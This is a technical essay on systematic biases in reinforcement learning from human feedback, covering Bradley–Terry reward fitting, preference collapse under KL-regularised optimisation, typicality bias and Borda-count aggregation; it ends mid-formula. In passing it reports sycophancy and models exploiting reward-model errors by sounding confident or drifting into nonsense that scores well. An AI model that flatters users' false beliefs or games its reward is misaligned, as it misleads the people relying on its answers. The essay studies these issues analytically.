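# Systematic biases in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what they mean for factual tasks

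## How the standard pipeline works and where it can distort

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give any answer a single score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. The method suits tasks that are hard to specify but easy to judge, such as writing a helpful reply.

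Researchers first used the technique on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to a broad range of instructions, starting from OpenAI's GPT-3, and called the result InstructGPT. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain nothing beyond the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. These figures compare the fully trained InstructGPT with a model that had none of this tuning, so they do not isolate the effect of the preference stage.

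RLHF trains a model to produce responses that people approve of. Approval is nearly all one wants from a birthday toast, but when a question has a true answer, approval is a proxy for correctness. Whether that proxy is good enough depends on what happens at each stage of the pipeline.

### One prompt through the three stages

Take the question "Can an astronaut on the Moon see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye?" The true answer is no, and many people believe otherwise. (The percentages for this prompt are invented, to make the arithmetic visible.)

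The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and a pretrained model learns to imitate those answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors using a screening test and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. The resulting model answers like an assistant and later serves as the reference model. Suppose it answers the Great Wall question with a correct "no" 70% of the time and a false "yes" 30% of the time.

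Reward modelling comes next. The fine-tuned model produces pairs of answers and raters choose between them. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts. Among the customer prompts in that set, questions to be answered made up only 15%, while open-ended generation made up 45.6%. To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the two answers, and r(x, y) for the score of an answer. Then

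P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the loss

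L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))].

Here y_w is the answer the rater chose, y_l is the one the rater rejected, and E is the average over all comparisons. The loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the observed shares of raters who chose each answer. If 60% of raters pick the false "yes", perhaps because it is familiar and sounds assured, the false answer will score log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than the other answer.

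These formulas use only the difference between two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy that training aims at. The scale therefore has no zero point that could separate true answers from false ones, and when both answers in a pair are false, one still counts as the preferred answer.

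In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score well. This needs prompts but no new human labels; Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers, and π_ref is the reference model. The average E now runs over prompts and over answers drawn from the policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy gives answers that the reference model would seldom give. The KL weight β sets how heavily such departures are penalised, so training with a small β optimises the reward strongly. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of text on which the reward model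 is accurate and preserves some variety in the answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The policy π\* gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). Dividing by Z(x), the sum of that product over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the objective by β and reversing its sign turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β, which equals KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x) by the definition of π\*. The choice of policy does not affect Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*.

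For two answers, the solution multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(score gap/β). In the Great Wall example, the odds of a false "yes" start at 30 to 70. With β = 1, they rise by a factor of 1.5, and the false answer's share goes from 30% to 39%. With β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the share goes to 96%. The model would then give the wrong answer almost every time, although the raters split only 60 to 40. This near-disappearance of answers that a sizeable minority prefers is called preference collapse. These figures describe the ideal end point, π\*. Real training runs for a limited number of steps on a network that shares its parameters across all prompts, and it can stop well short of that point.

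Rafailov and colleagues also showed how to aim at the same solution without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), turns the solution around to express the reward through the policy: r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Substituted into the Bradley–Terry formula, the awkward term Z(x) cancels, because it is the same for both answers. What remains is a loss that depends only on the policy, the reference model and the comparisons:

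L(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))].

Developers can minimise this directly, without reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the method is simpler to implement and more stable to train. In practice the two routes can produce different models from the same data. But they share the same end point, so switching to DPO does not remove distortions in the comparisons or in the formula for π\*.

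### Errors that more data removes, and errors that it does not

Random error occurs when, for example, every rater knows the truth about the Great Wall but one in five clicks the wrong button by mistake. In a handful of comparisons, the false answer could win by chance. In a thousand, it has practically no chance of winning. The mistakes narrow the gap between the scores, but the right answer still scores higher.

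In the earlier example, 60% of raters sincerely choose the false answer. With 100 comparisons, the measured share is uncertain by about five percentage points, and with 10,000, by about half a point. The extra data only makes it more certain that the reward model ranks the false answer first. Systematic bias is the part of the error that would remain with unlimited comparisons of the same kind. A different kind of comparison, made by raters who look the question up, would quickly remove this particular bias.

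Bias can enter the pipeline in four places, and the most obvious is the raters' choices. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the training signal is human approval, not a measurement of what is good, so a model can gain by exploiting the difference. One way is to sound confident. They cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

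The fitted reward can be wrong even when every label is right. Many scoring rules can fit the same comparisons, and Casper and colleagues note that this ambiguity can persist even with infinite data. If correct answers in the training set also tend to sound confident, a network can fit the labels by scoring confidence. Adding pairs that compare a confident false answer with a hesitant correct one would expose the mistake, but adding more pairs with the same correlation would not.

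Combining different people's preferences into one score can also distort the results. A 60–40 split produces the same 0.41-point gap between two answers' scores whether every rater is unsure or 60% are certain of one answer and 40% are certain of the other. Standard methods treat such disagreement as noise, and Casper and colleagues argue that the majority's preferences therefore prevail. The preferences also come from a particular group of people. Ouyang and colleagues stated that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of their labellers and researchers, not to any broader notion of human values.

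The last step is optimisation, where the factor exp(r/β) can turn a small lead in reward into near-certainty. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that this step introduces a bias even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, because the KL penalty carries the reference model's own biases into the result. Strong optimisation also exploits mistakes in the reward model. Casper and colleagues report that, without a KL penalty, language models in early experiments often drifted into nonsensical text that scored well.

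*Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course slides, divides the pipeline differently, into elicitation, learning, aggregation and decision, where "decision" means choosing when to follow people's stated preferences and when to override them. According to the slides, biases at different stages can compound. If a system serves one group poorly, that group uses it less and provides less data, so the system then serves it even worse. Correcting bias at a single stage may therefore leave much of the problem in place.

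### Biased relative to what

An estimate is biased only relative to the value it should equal. Studies of RLHF do not all use the same target for this comparison, but three targets recur.

Some researchers want the policy to reproduce the spread of people's preferences. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and it can't learn that from a model that always names the favourite. By this standard, the policy should be preference matching, meaning that it gives answers in the proportions implied by the reward model.

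Winning comparisons is a different target from maximizing average benefit to users, because a comparison records which answer won but not by how much. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two types of action. Type A always has value 1 to the evaluator. Type B has value 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% the evaluator overlooks its merit and gives it 0. A therefore wins 60% of the comparisons, although B averages 4 even by the evaluator's own values. A policy that matched those preferences would choose A 60% of the time and deliver an average value of 2.2, compared with 4 for always choosing B.

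Truth is a different standard from both preference matching and average benefit. Rafailov and colleagues remark that a model should know of a misconception held by 50% of people, but should certainly not assert it in 50% of its answers. In the Great Wall example, a preference-matching policy says "yes" 60% of the time, so it is wrong more often than right even though it reflects the raters' preferences without bias. A policy that always says "no" is always right, but it is badly biased as a reflection of those preferences. Average benefit agrees with truth only to the extent that the measure of benefit counts being right. If users enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, and the measure records enjoyment, it will reward answers that confirm false beliefs.

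Whether answers should vary depends on the question. Casper and colleagues consider an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is "yes". It does better to say "probably" every time than to say "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth, because every user then learns that the answer is uncertain. For matters of taste, or for the balance of men and women in generated stories, people may want a spread of answers. A proof that RLHF suppresses minority preferences therefore does not prove that it damages factual accuracy, since the suppression does great harm to accuracy if the minority is right but none if it is mistaken.

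### The 2023 survey

Casper and colleagues surveyed the known problems with RLHF, and later work usually starts from their survey. They call a problem tractable if better methods could reasonably address it within the RLHF framework, and fundamental if solving it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Better practice can ease a fundamental problem but not fully solve it.

| Part of the pipeline | Tractable problems | Fundamental problems |
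|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 |
| Policy | 4 | 2 |
| Joint training of reward model and policy | 2 | 0 |

The fundamental problems most relevant to factual tasks are that people cannot evaluate difficult work well and that answers can mislead them. The survey also classifies representing a diverse society with one reward function as a fundamental problem, though its appendix describes this as a limitation of AI alignment in general, not of RLHF in particular. It classifies the loss of variety in answers as tractable, since other forms of reinforcement learning could aim for a distribution of answers.

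This split differs from the one between random and systematic error. The authors class common misconceptions among raters as simple human mistakes, a tractable problem for which they prescribe better working conditions and quality control. But a shared misconception, such as the one in the Great Wall example, is a systematic bias, and adding more raters who share it will not help. A question that raters could not settle even with time and sources would be a harder case.

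The survey is limited as evidence because it assembles other people's findings and arguments and does not measure how large each problem is in a working assistant. Its authors called the boundary between the two categories soft and several of their own classifications marginal. They held that RLHF had not cured sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's belief when it is false or unwarranted, and could amplify it in some cases, but that it was unclear how much RLHF causes it. They advised combining RLHF with other safeguards that would not fail when RLHF does.

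### RLHF among other training signals in 2026

In 2023, Casper and colleagues called RLHF the central method for fine-tuning leading language models, citing GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat. By 2026, it is used alongside other training signals. Bista's 2026 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, covers RLHF and reasoning models in the same part and includes objectives based on verifiers, which are programs that check an answer. The textbook reflects what is now taught in the field but doesn't measure what each company uses. RLHF's share of current training is uncertain, because measuring it would require developers to disclose how they train their models, as Casper and colleagues urged in 2023.

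The alternatives change different parts of the pipeline. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes as learning objectives from a pretrained AI system, replaces the human rater with a model. If the model's judgments are comparisons, the Bradley–Terry fit and the KL-regularised objective can stay the same, in which case any bias that arises in them also remains. A verifiable reward is computed by checking the answer against a known result or source, so the score doesn't depend on a rater's approval. However, many of the questions people ask an assistant have no such result or source to check against.

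## Mathematical analysis of the optimisation step: how minority preferences disappear

Xiao and colleagues show that RLHF can distort preferences even with a perfect reward model. In their first example, 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, so the first answer scores slightly higher. With no penalty for leaving the reference model, the policy maximises its average score by always giving that answer, and the preference of the 49% disappears. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) calls this failure distribution collapse and distinguishes it from errors in the reward, since it would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

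The KL penalty prevents minority preferences from disappearing completely, but it introduces the reference model's biases. Xiao and colleagues posted their paper in May 2024 and revised it in August 2025, and the University of Pennsylvania reports that it was published in a special issue of the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*.

### How the reference model multiplies the preference

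Consider a prompt with two answers. Let p be the share of raters who prefer the first, and q the reference model's share for it, counting only these two. Substituting the Bradley–Terry odds p/(1 − p) for exp(r₁ − r₂) in the solution of the KL objective gives

π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = [q/(1 − q)] · [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

Suppose raters split 70 to 30. The table gives the majority's answer's share under the optimal policy.

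| Reference model's split (majority's answer first) | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 70% | 99.98% |
| 90 to 10 | 95% | 99.998% |
| 10 to 90 | 21% | 99.8% |

Only an even reference model combined with β = 1 reproduces the raters' split. With β = 1, the bias favours whichever answer the reference model already preferred, which can be the minority's. For example, if the reference model gives the majority's answer 10% and the minority's 90%, the minority's answer ends up with 79%. With β = 0.1, the raters' odds of 7 to 3 rise to the tenth power, about 4,800 to 1. These odds outweigh a 10 to 90 reference split in either direction, so the minority's answer almost disappears in both cases.

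Tuning β does not solve the problem. For the reference model split 10 to 90, a β of about 0.28 would give 70%. For the one split 90 to 10, no value works, because the policy's share is close to 90% when β is very large and rises as β falls. Developers normally choose one β for all prompts, but the reference model's split varies between prompts.

Xiao and colleagues assume that the network can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the exact optimum. They accept that stopping training early reduces the bias somewhat, but this does not change the training target.

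They use the term preference collapse only for the extreme case, in which the reference model gives one of the two answers a probability of 0 or 1 and no finite reward can change it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimal policy does too, and therefore cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but the minority's answer can still become very rare. With the 90 to 10 reference model and β = 0.1, it keeps a probability of about one in 43,000, so someone who asks the question a few times will almost certainly never see it.

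The Bayesian reading in the 2022 paper's title, in which the reference model is a prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and the optimal policy is the posterior, raises a harder objection. A prior is supposed to affect the posterior, so the multiplication is not in itself an error. Whether it counts as a bias depends on what the reference probabilities contain. They contain a lot of information about which strings of words are sensible English, which any developer wants to keep. They also reflect how often a view appeared in the training text, which is poor evidence of how today's users divide. The KL penalty cannot keep the information about language while dropping the information about how common each view was.

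### Why other divergences do not help

A natural thought is to measure departure from the reference model differently. The KL divergence belongs to a family, the f-divergences, which average some convex function f of the ratio π/π_ref over the reference model's answers. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives KL. For any member of the family, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · g((r(x, y) − λ)/β)

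for every answer that keeps some probability. Here g is the inverse of the derivative of f, and λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The choice of f changes how the policy responds to the reward, but the reference probability still multiplies the result.

The alternatives are worse than KL in one respect. Xiao and colleagues show that, unless f is essentially the KL function, the policy fails to match the raters' split even with β = 1 and an even reference model. For example, with raters at 70 to 30 and β = 1, the squared penalty f(u) = (u − 1)²/2 gives the majority's answer 71% when the reference model is even. It gives that answer 98% with the 90 to 10 reference model and 18% with the 10 to 90 one, both further from 70% than the results with KL.

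### Deriving the preference-matching regulariser

Xiao and colleagues therefore drop the KL penalty and ask what function R(π) one should add to the reward instead, so that the best policy gives each answer its preference-matching share, exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all answers. For one prompt with answers numbered i = 1, …, k, the policy maximises

Σ πᵢ(rᵢ + R(πᵢ)), with the πᵢ adding up to one.

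At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must gain nothing, so the derivative is the same for every answer:

rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢR′(πᵢ) = constant.

If the policy matches preferences, then rᵢ = log πᵢ + constant. Substituting this gives a differential equation for R:

R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of πR(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π yields

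R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

Neither constant affects which policy is optimal, because C₁ adds the same amount to the value of every policy, and C₂/π, averaged over the policy, always comes to C₂ times the number of answers. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the Shannon entropy H(π), which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The new objective is to maximise E[r] + H(π).

At β = 1, preference matching differs from standard RLHF by one term. The KL penalty already contains an entropy term, since −KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + E[log π_ref]. Preference matching keeps H(π) and deletes E[log π_ref], which amounts to using a reference model that gives every possible string the same probability. Entropy bonuses have a long history in reinforcement learning, where engineers tune their weight for performance. Preference matching instead fixes the weight at one on the Bradley–Terry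 scale, because a larger weight would make the model's split between answers more even than the raters' and a smaller one would make it more lopsided.

Removing the reference term also removes the information about which strings are sensible. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token (a word or part of a word). Low values usually indicate natural text. For OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, perplexity was about 2,344 with the pure entropy term and about 7 with standard RLHF. For Llama-2-7B the figures were 7.15 and 5.48, and one sample of its output repeated the word "thank" many times. The likely cause is that nonsense strings vastly outnumber sensible ones, since OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens. If the reward model hasn't learned to score nonsense very low, these strings together receive a large share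 of the probability.

Their conditional variant restores the reference model where it is needed. It sets a threshold t (α in their paper) and uses two regularisers:

- −log π(y|x) for answers with π_ref(y|x) ≥ t;
- −log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for all other answers.

The optimal policy matches preferences exactly among the answers above the threshold. Below the threshold, the reference probability still multiplies the result, which keeps the probability of nonsense low.

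### Tests on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B

In the 2024 version, Xiao and colleagues used a public dataset of 112,000 training comparisons and 12,500 test cases for their experiments. For each test prompt, they generated two answers, converted the policy's probabilities for them into a two-way split, and computed the KL divergence from the split implied by the reward model. They call the average over prompts the preference matching divergence, and it is zero when the two splits match. Their main results are below, with length in tokens.

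| Model and method | Divergence | Length | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, standard | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, conditional, t = 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, standard | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, conditional, t = 0.5 | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

The divergence fell by about 29% and 41%, but answers more than doubled in length and became less natural as measured by perplexity. Average length was between 253 and 257 tokens in several settings, which suggests a limit on output length. Answers plausibly grew longer because −log π accumulates over tokens, so a longer answer can receive a larger bonus, which the reference model no longer offsets for likely text. Entropy fell even though the method is built on an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method concentrates the policy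 on answers above the threshold.

The two headline figures also come from different values of β. The experiments divide the learned reward by β and treat the result as the reward, on the argument that this may approximate people's true preferences better than the raw scores do. At β = 0.1, the policy is therefore trained to match score gaps ten times as large as the learned ones. A 60 to 40 split under the raw scores would become 98 to 2, so a policy could match the target well and still almost never give the minority's answer. At β = 1, the case the theory covers, the best OPT-1.3B result was a fall from 1.17 to 0.89, or 24%.

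The theorem's guarantee for whole answers probably does not carry over to the experiments. With a perplexity of 5, a particular answer of 100 tokens has a probability of around 5⁻¹⁰⁰, far below a threshold of 0.3. If the threshold applied to whole answers, none of this length would pass, and the conditional method would be identical to standard RLHF. Since the results differ, the experiments presumably apply the threshold to single tokens. In that case, the optimal policy still weights each answer by the reference probabilities of its less likely tokens.

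### String probabilities and opinions

A more basic doubt concerns what the divergence measures. Xiao and colleagues took two random answers to each prompt and found that the reference model's split between them was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's splits were much more even. They present this as evidence that the conditions for preference collapse occur in practice. But they concede that answer length may explain the reference model's lopsided splits, because a string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks with every token added.

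At a perplexity of 5, an answer of 100 tokens is about 5²⁰, or roughly 10¹⁴, times as probable as one of 120 tokens, so the split between them is practically 100 to 0 even if both recommend the same dish to the restaurant chain. A model can word an opinion in countless ways, and the probability that it expresses the opinion is the sum over all of them. We therefore learn almost nothing about that probability by comparing one wording with another.

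The theoretical argument still holds despite this objection. If every wording of a view earns the same score, summing over wordings gives the same formula as before, with q now meaning the reference model's total share for that view. The objection is a bigger problem for the proposed remedy, preference matching, which gives each string a weight of exp(r). The total for a view then grows with the number of ways to word it, and long answers have far more possible wordings than short ones. If two views had equal scores, one with ten times as many acceptable wordings would get ten times the share.

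A direct test would sample a few hundred answers to the restaurant question, sort them by the dish they recommend and compare the counts with the raters' split. None of the metrics in the 2024 version does this. Xiao and colleagues cite Santurkar and colleagues, who found in 2023 that language models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. That finding is much closer to what the test would measure, but it does not show that the optimisation step is the cause.

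### Measured losses of variety

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another. They compared models before and after the preference stage, which separates the effect of that stage from that of supervised fine-tuning. They used 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models to summarise Reddit posts and follow instructions. For each of 500 prompts, they drew 16 answers directly from the policy's own distribution.

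Variety was measured in three ways: the number of distinct word sequences, the similarity of meaning according to a separate language model, and how often sentences from different answers contradicted rather than implied one another. RLHF substantially reduced the variety of answers to a given prompt compared with supervised fine-tuning. Across different prompts, the reduction was smaller and appeared only on some of the measures. However, RLHF answers won more comparisons on new kinds of input, such as news articles for a model trained on Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge in place of humans.

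Kirk and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their summarisation experiments. At that setting the theory predicts severe sharpening, since a 60 to 40 split among raters becomes odds of about 3,300 to 1 before including the reference model's factor. The measured loss of variety agrees with the theory in direction, but the measures used only the text, not the raters' opinions. Some of this loss could even improve the summaries, because if two summaries of the same post contradict each other, at least one of them is probably wrong.

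The later paper *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* tracked a series of models through each training step and found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect variety differently, depending on whether variety is measured in the model's next-token predictions or in finished answers. Comparing a base model with a deployed assistant therefore cannot show how much variety the preference stage removed.

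### Raters who prefer typical text

None of these measurements explains why the variety disappears. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer an explanation that starts with the raters. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, and tend to judge it truer and better. If raters carry this habit into their comparisons, the reward will contain a bonus for typical text. Zhang and colleagues measure typicality by the log-probability that a base model gives to an answer and write the reward as

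r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Putting this into the solution of the KL objective gives

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

With α = 0, the reference probability has an exponent of one, as in the analysis by Xiao and colleagues. A positive α raises this exponent, γ, above one, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. For example, if two equally useful answers have reference shares of 60% and 40% and α = 0.5, the more common answer rises to 65% with β = 1 (γ = 1.5) and to 92% with β = 0.1 (γ = 6). The effect should therefore be strongest where many answers are equally good, as with jokes or stories.

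To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07. Both values are very unlikely to be due to chance.

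This is good evidence that helpfulness ratings rise with typicality, but weaker evidence of a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and a well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful. The estimate of 0.57 also cannot be used directly in the formula for γ, because it is based on log-probability per token and a rating scale, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer and the reward model's scale.

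The two explanations can both be true, but they define bias differently. Xiao and colleagues treat the raters' split as the correct result and any influence of the reference model as a distortion. Zhang and colleagues object to what the raters add and want to recover the base model's variety, so their ideal policy keeps the reference model's spread across equally useful answers. The two remedies also interact. If raters favour typical text, a preference-matching policy is proportional to exp(r_true) · π_ref^α, so the raters' choices restore the reference model's influence that the new regulariser removed.

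Zhang and colleagues propose changing the prompt instead of the training. The user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request and recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. Direct requests for a US state kept returning a few names, such as California and Texas, while the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out were close to the frequencies in a large collection of web text. Much of the lost variety is evidently still in the model, and a different request can bring it out. That finding doesn't favour typicality over the KL penalty as the cause, since either could narrow the answers to a direct request while leaving the answers to other requests varied.

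The stated probabilities may not be what helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all possible answers, using simple questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possibilities and Verbalized Sampling covered 77.6%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Part of the difference came from the instruction's position. When the plain request also went into the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, GPT-4o's coverage fell to 76.3%.

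### Collapse without human raters

Raters' taste for typical text does not fully explain the loss of variety, which often occurs even when no rater is involved. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in several domains have seen policies settle on a few of many equally rewarded solutions, and its title attributes this to maximising average reward.

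*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how training can lose variety when the reward only passes or fails an answer, as many verifiable rewards do. The ideal policy would give every passing answer in the same proportions as the reference model and never give a failing one. A real network may be unable to represent that policy exactly. Training then favours the policy with the highest score among those the network can represent, where the score is the share of passing answers minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a varied policy passes 95% of the time at a divergence of 1, and a narrow one passes every time at a divergence of 6. The narrow policy scores higher whenever β is below 0.01. As β shrinks, any advantage in the pass rate eventually outweighs closeness to the reference model, however much variety is lost.

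The paper describes this as a qualitative prediction. It differs from Xiao and colleagues' argument, in which the policy could represent any distribution and the reward distinguished between competing answers. Here all passing answers earn the same reward, yet most of them can still disappear. Replacing raters with a checker removes the raters' bias towards typical text, but a small β can still narrow the policy. Papers in 2026 were still proposing remedies applied during training, including *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026).

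## Mathematical analysis of aggregation: what one reward model makes of many people

A reward model gives each answer a single score, but the people who compare answers may want different things. The analysis of optimisation took the scores as given. This section looks at how the Bradley–Terry fit turns conflicting choices into one score, and whether the highest-scoring answer benefits users most.

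Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. On a scale from 0 to 1, 60% of users value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5. The other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B, so an assistant that can give only one answer should give B.

Raters from this population report only their choices, not their values. Assume a rater with values u picks A over B with probability σ(s(u(A) − u(B))), where the choice sharpness s measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more. With s = 5, the larger group picks A 62% of the time, because the difference hardly matters to them, and the smaller group picks it less than 1% of the time. A wins about 38% of all comparisons, so the reward model correctly scores B higher. With s = 50, the larger group picks A 99% of the time, while the smaller group still almost never does. A now wins about 60% of comparisons and gets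 the higher score. The order flips at an s of about 16.

The raters' values are the same in both cases. When choices are noisy, a rater who barely cares chooses each answer almost equally often, so the data contain some information about how strongly people feel. When choices are sharp, that information is lost, because a rater who slightly prefers A looks the same in the data as one who strongly prefers it.

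### Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe this problem in general terms. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, income or instructions. They prove that a reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against all the possible alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

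Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, the derivative with respect to every score is zero, which means that for each answer y

Σ_z σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z P(y beats z).

Both sums run over all answers z, and y counts as tying with itself. The right side is y's Borda count times the number of answers. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score.

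With two answers, Borda count is a majority vote. A third answer can change which of the first two ranks higher. The table adds an answer C to the example and keeps s = 50.

| Answer | Value to 60% of users | Value to 40% of users | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 60% |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 20% |

Nearly all raters prefer B to C, but only the larger group prefers A to C. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. This is the better result, but it depends on C being in the pool. If three near-copies of A are added, A wins 54% of its comparisons and B wins 52%, so A scores highest again. Halpern and colleagues report a 2025 proof by Procaccia and colleagues that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-copies, and that giving less weight to answers that resemble many others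 removes this sensitivity. Language models often word the same answer in many ways, so the scores can depend on what the model tends to write as well as on what people want.

If every rater always picks the answer they value more, each rater contributes to an answer's Borda count the share of answers they rank below it. In effect, the fit replaces a person's value for an answer with its percentile among all the answers, so very high or very low values lose much of their weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Mentioning the grant would inconvenience them slightly and help the poorer students a great deal, but answers that mention it lose most comparisons.

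One advantage of percentiles is that a group cannot dominate the outcome simply by having extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous. They also note that people can sometimes gain under Borda count by misreporting their preferences, so raters who understood the system could try to steer it.

Under mild conditions, the Borda ranking is identical to the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer. Ordinary noise in raters' judgements may fit this description, but the grant example doesn't, because the variation is concentrated on one answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

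### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data. Each answer was a number a between 0 and 1. Its value was a if it was below 0.8, and otherwise either 2a or 0, depending on a hidden coin toss. The average value is a in both ranges, so an answer of 1 has the highest average value. But an answer of 0.79 has a higher Borda count, because it wins about 89% of its comparisons, while an answer of 1 wins only about 55%. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count.

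Their proposed fix, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation τ for each answer. For a comparison that answer 1 wins, the loss is

−log Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(τ₁² + τ₂²)),

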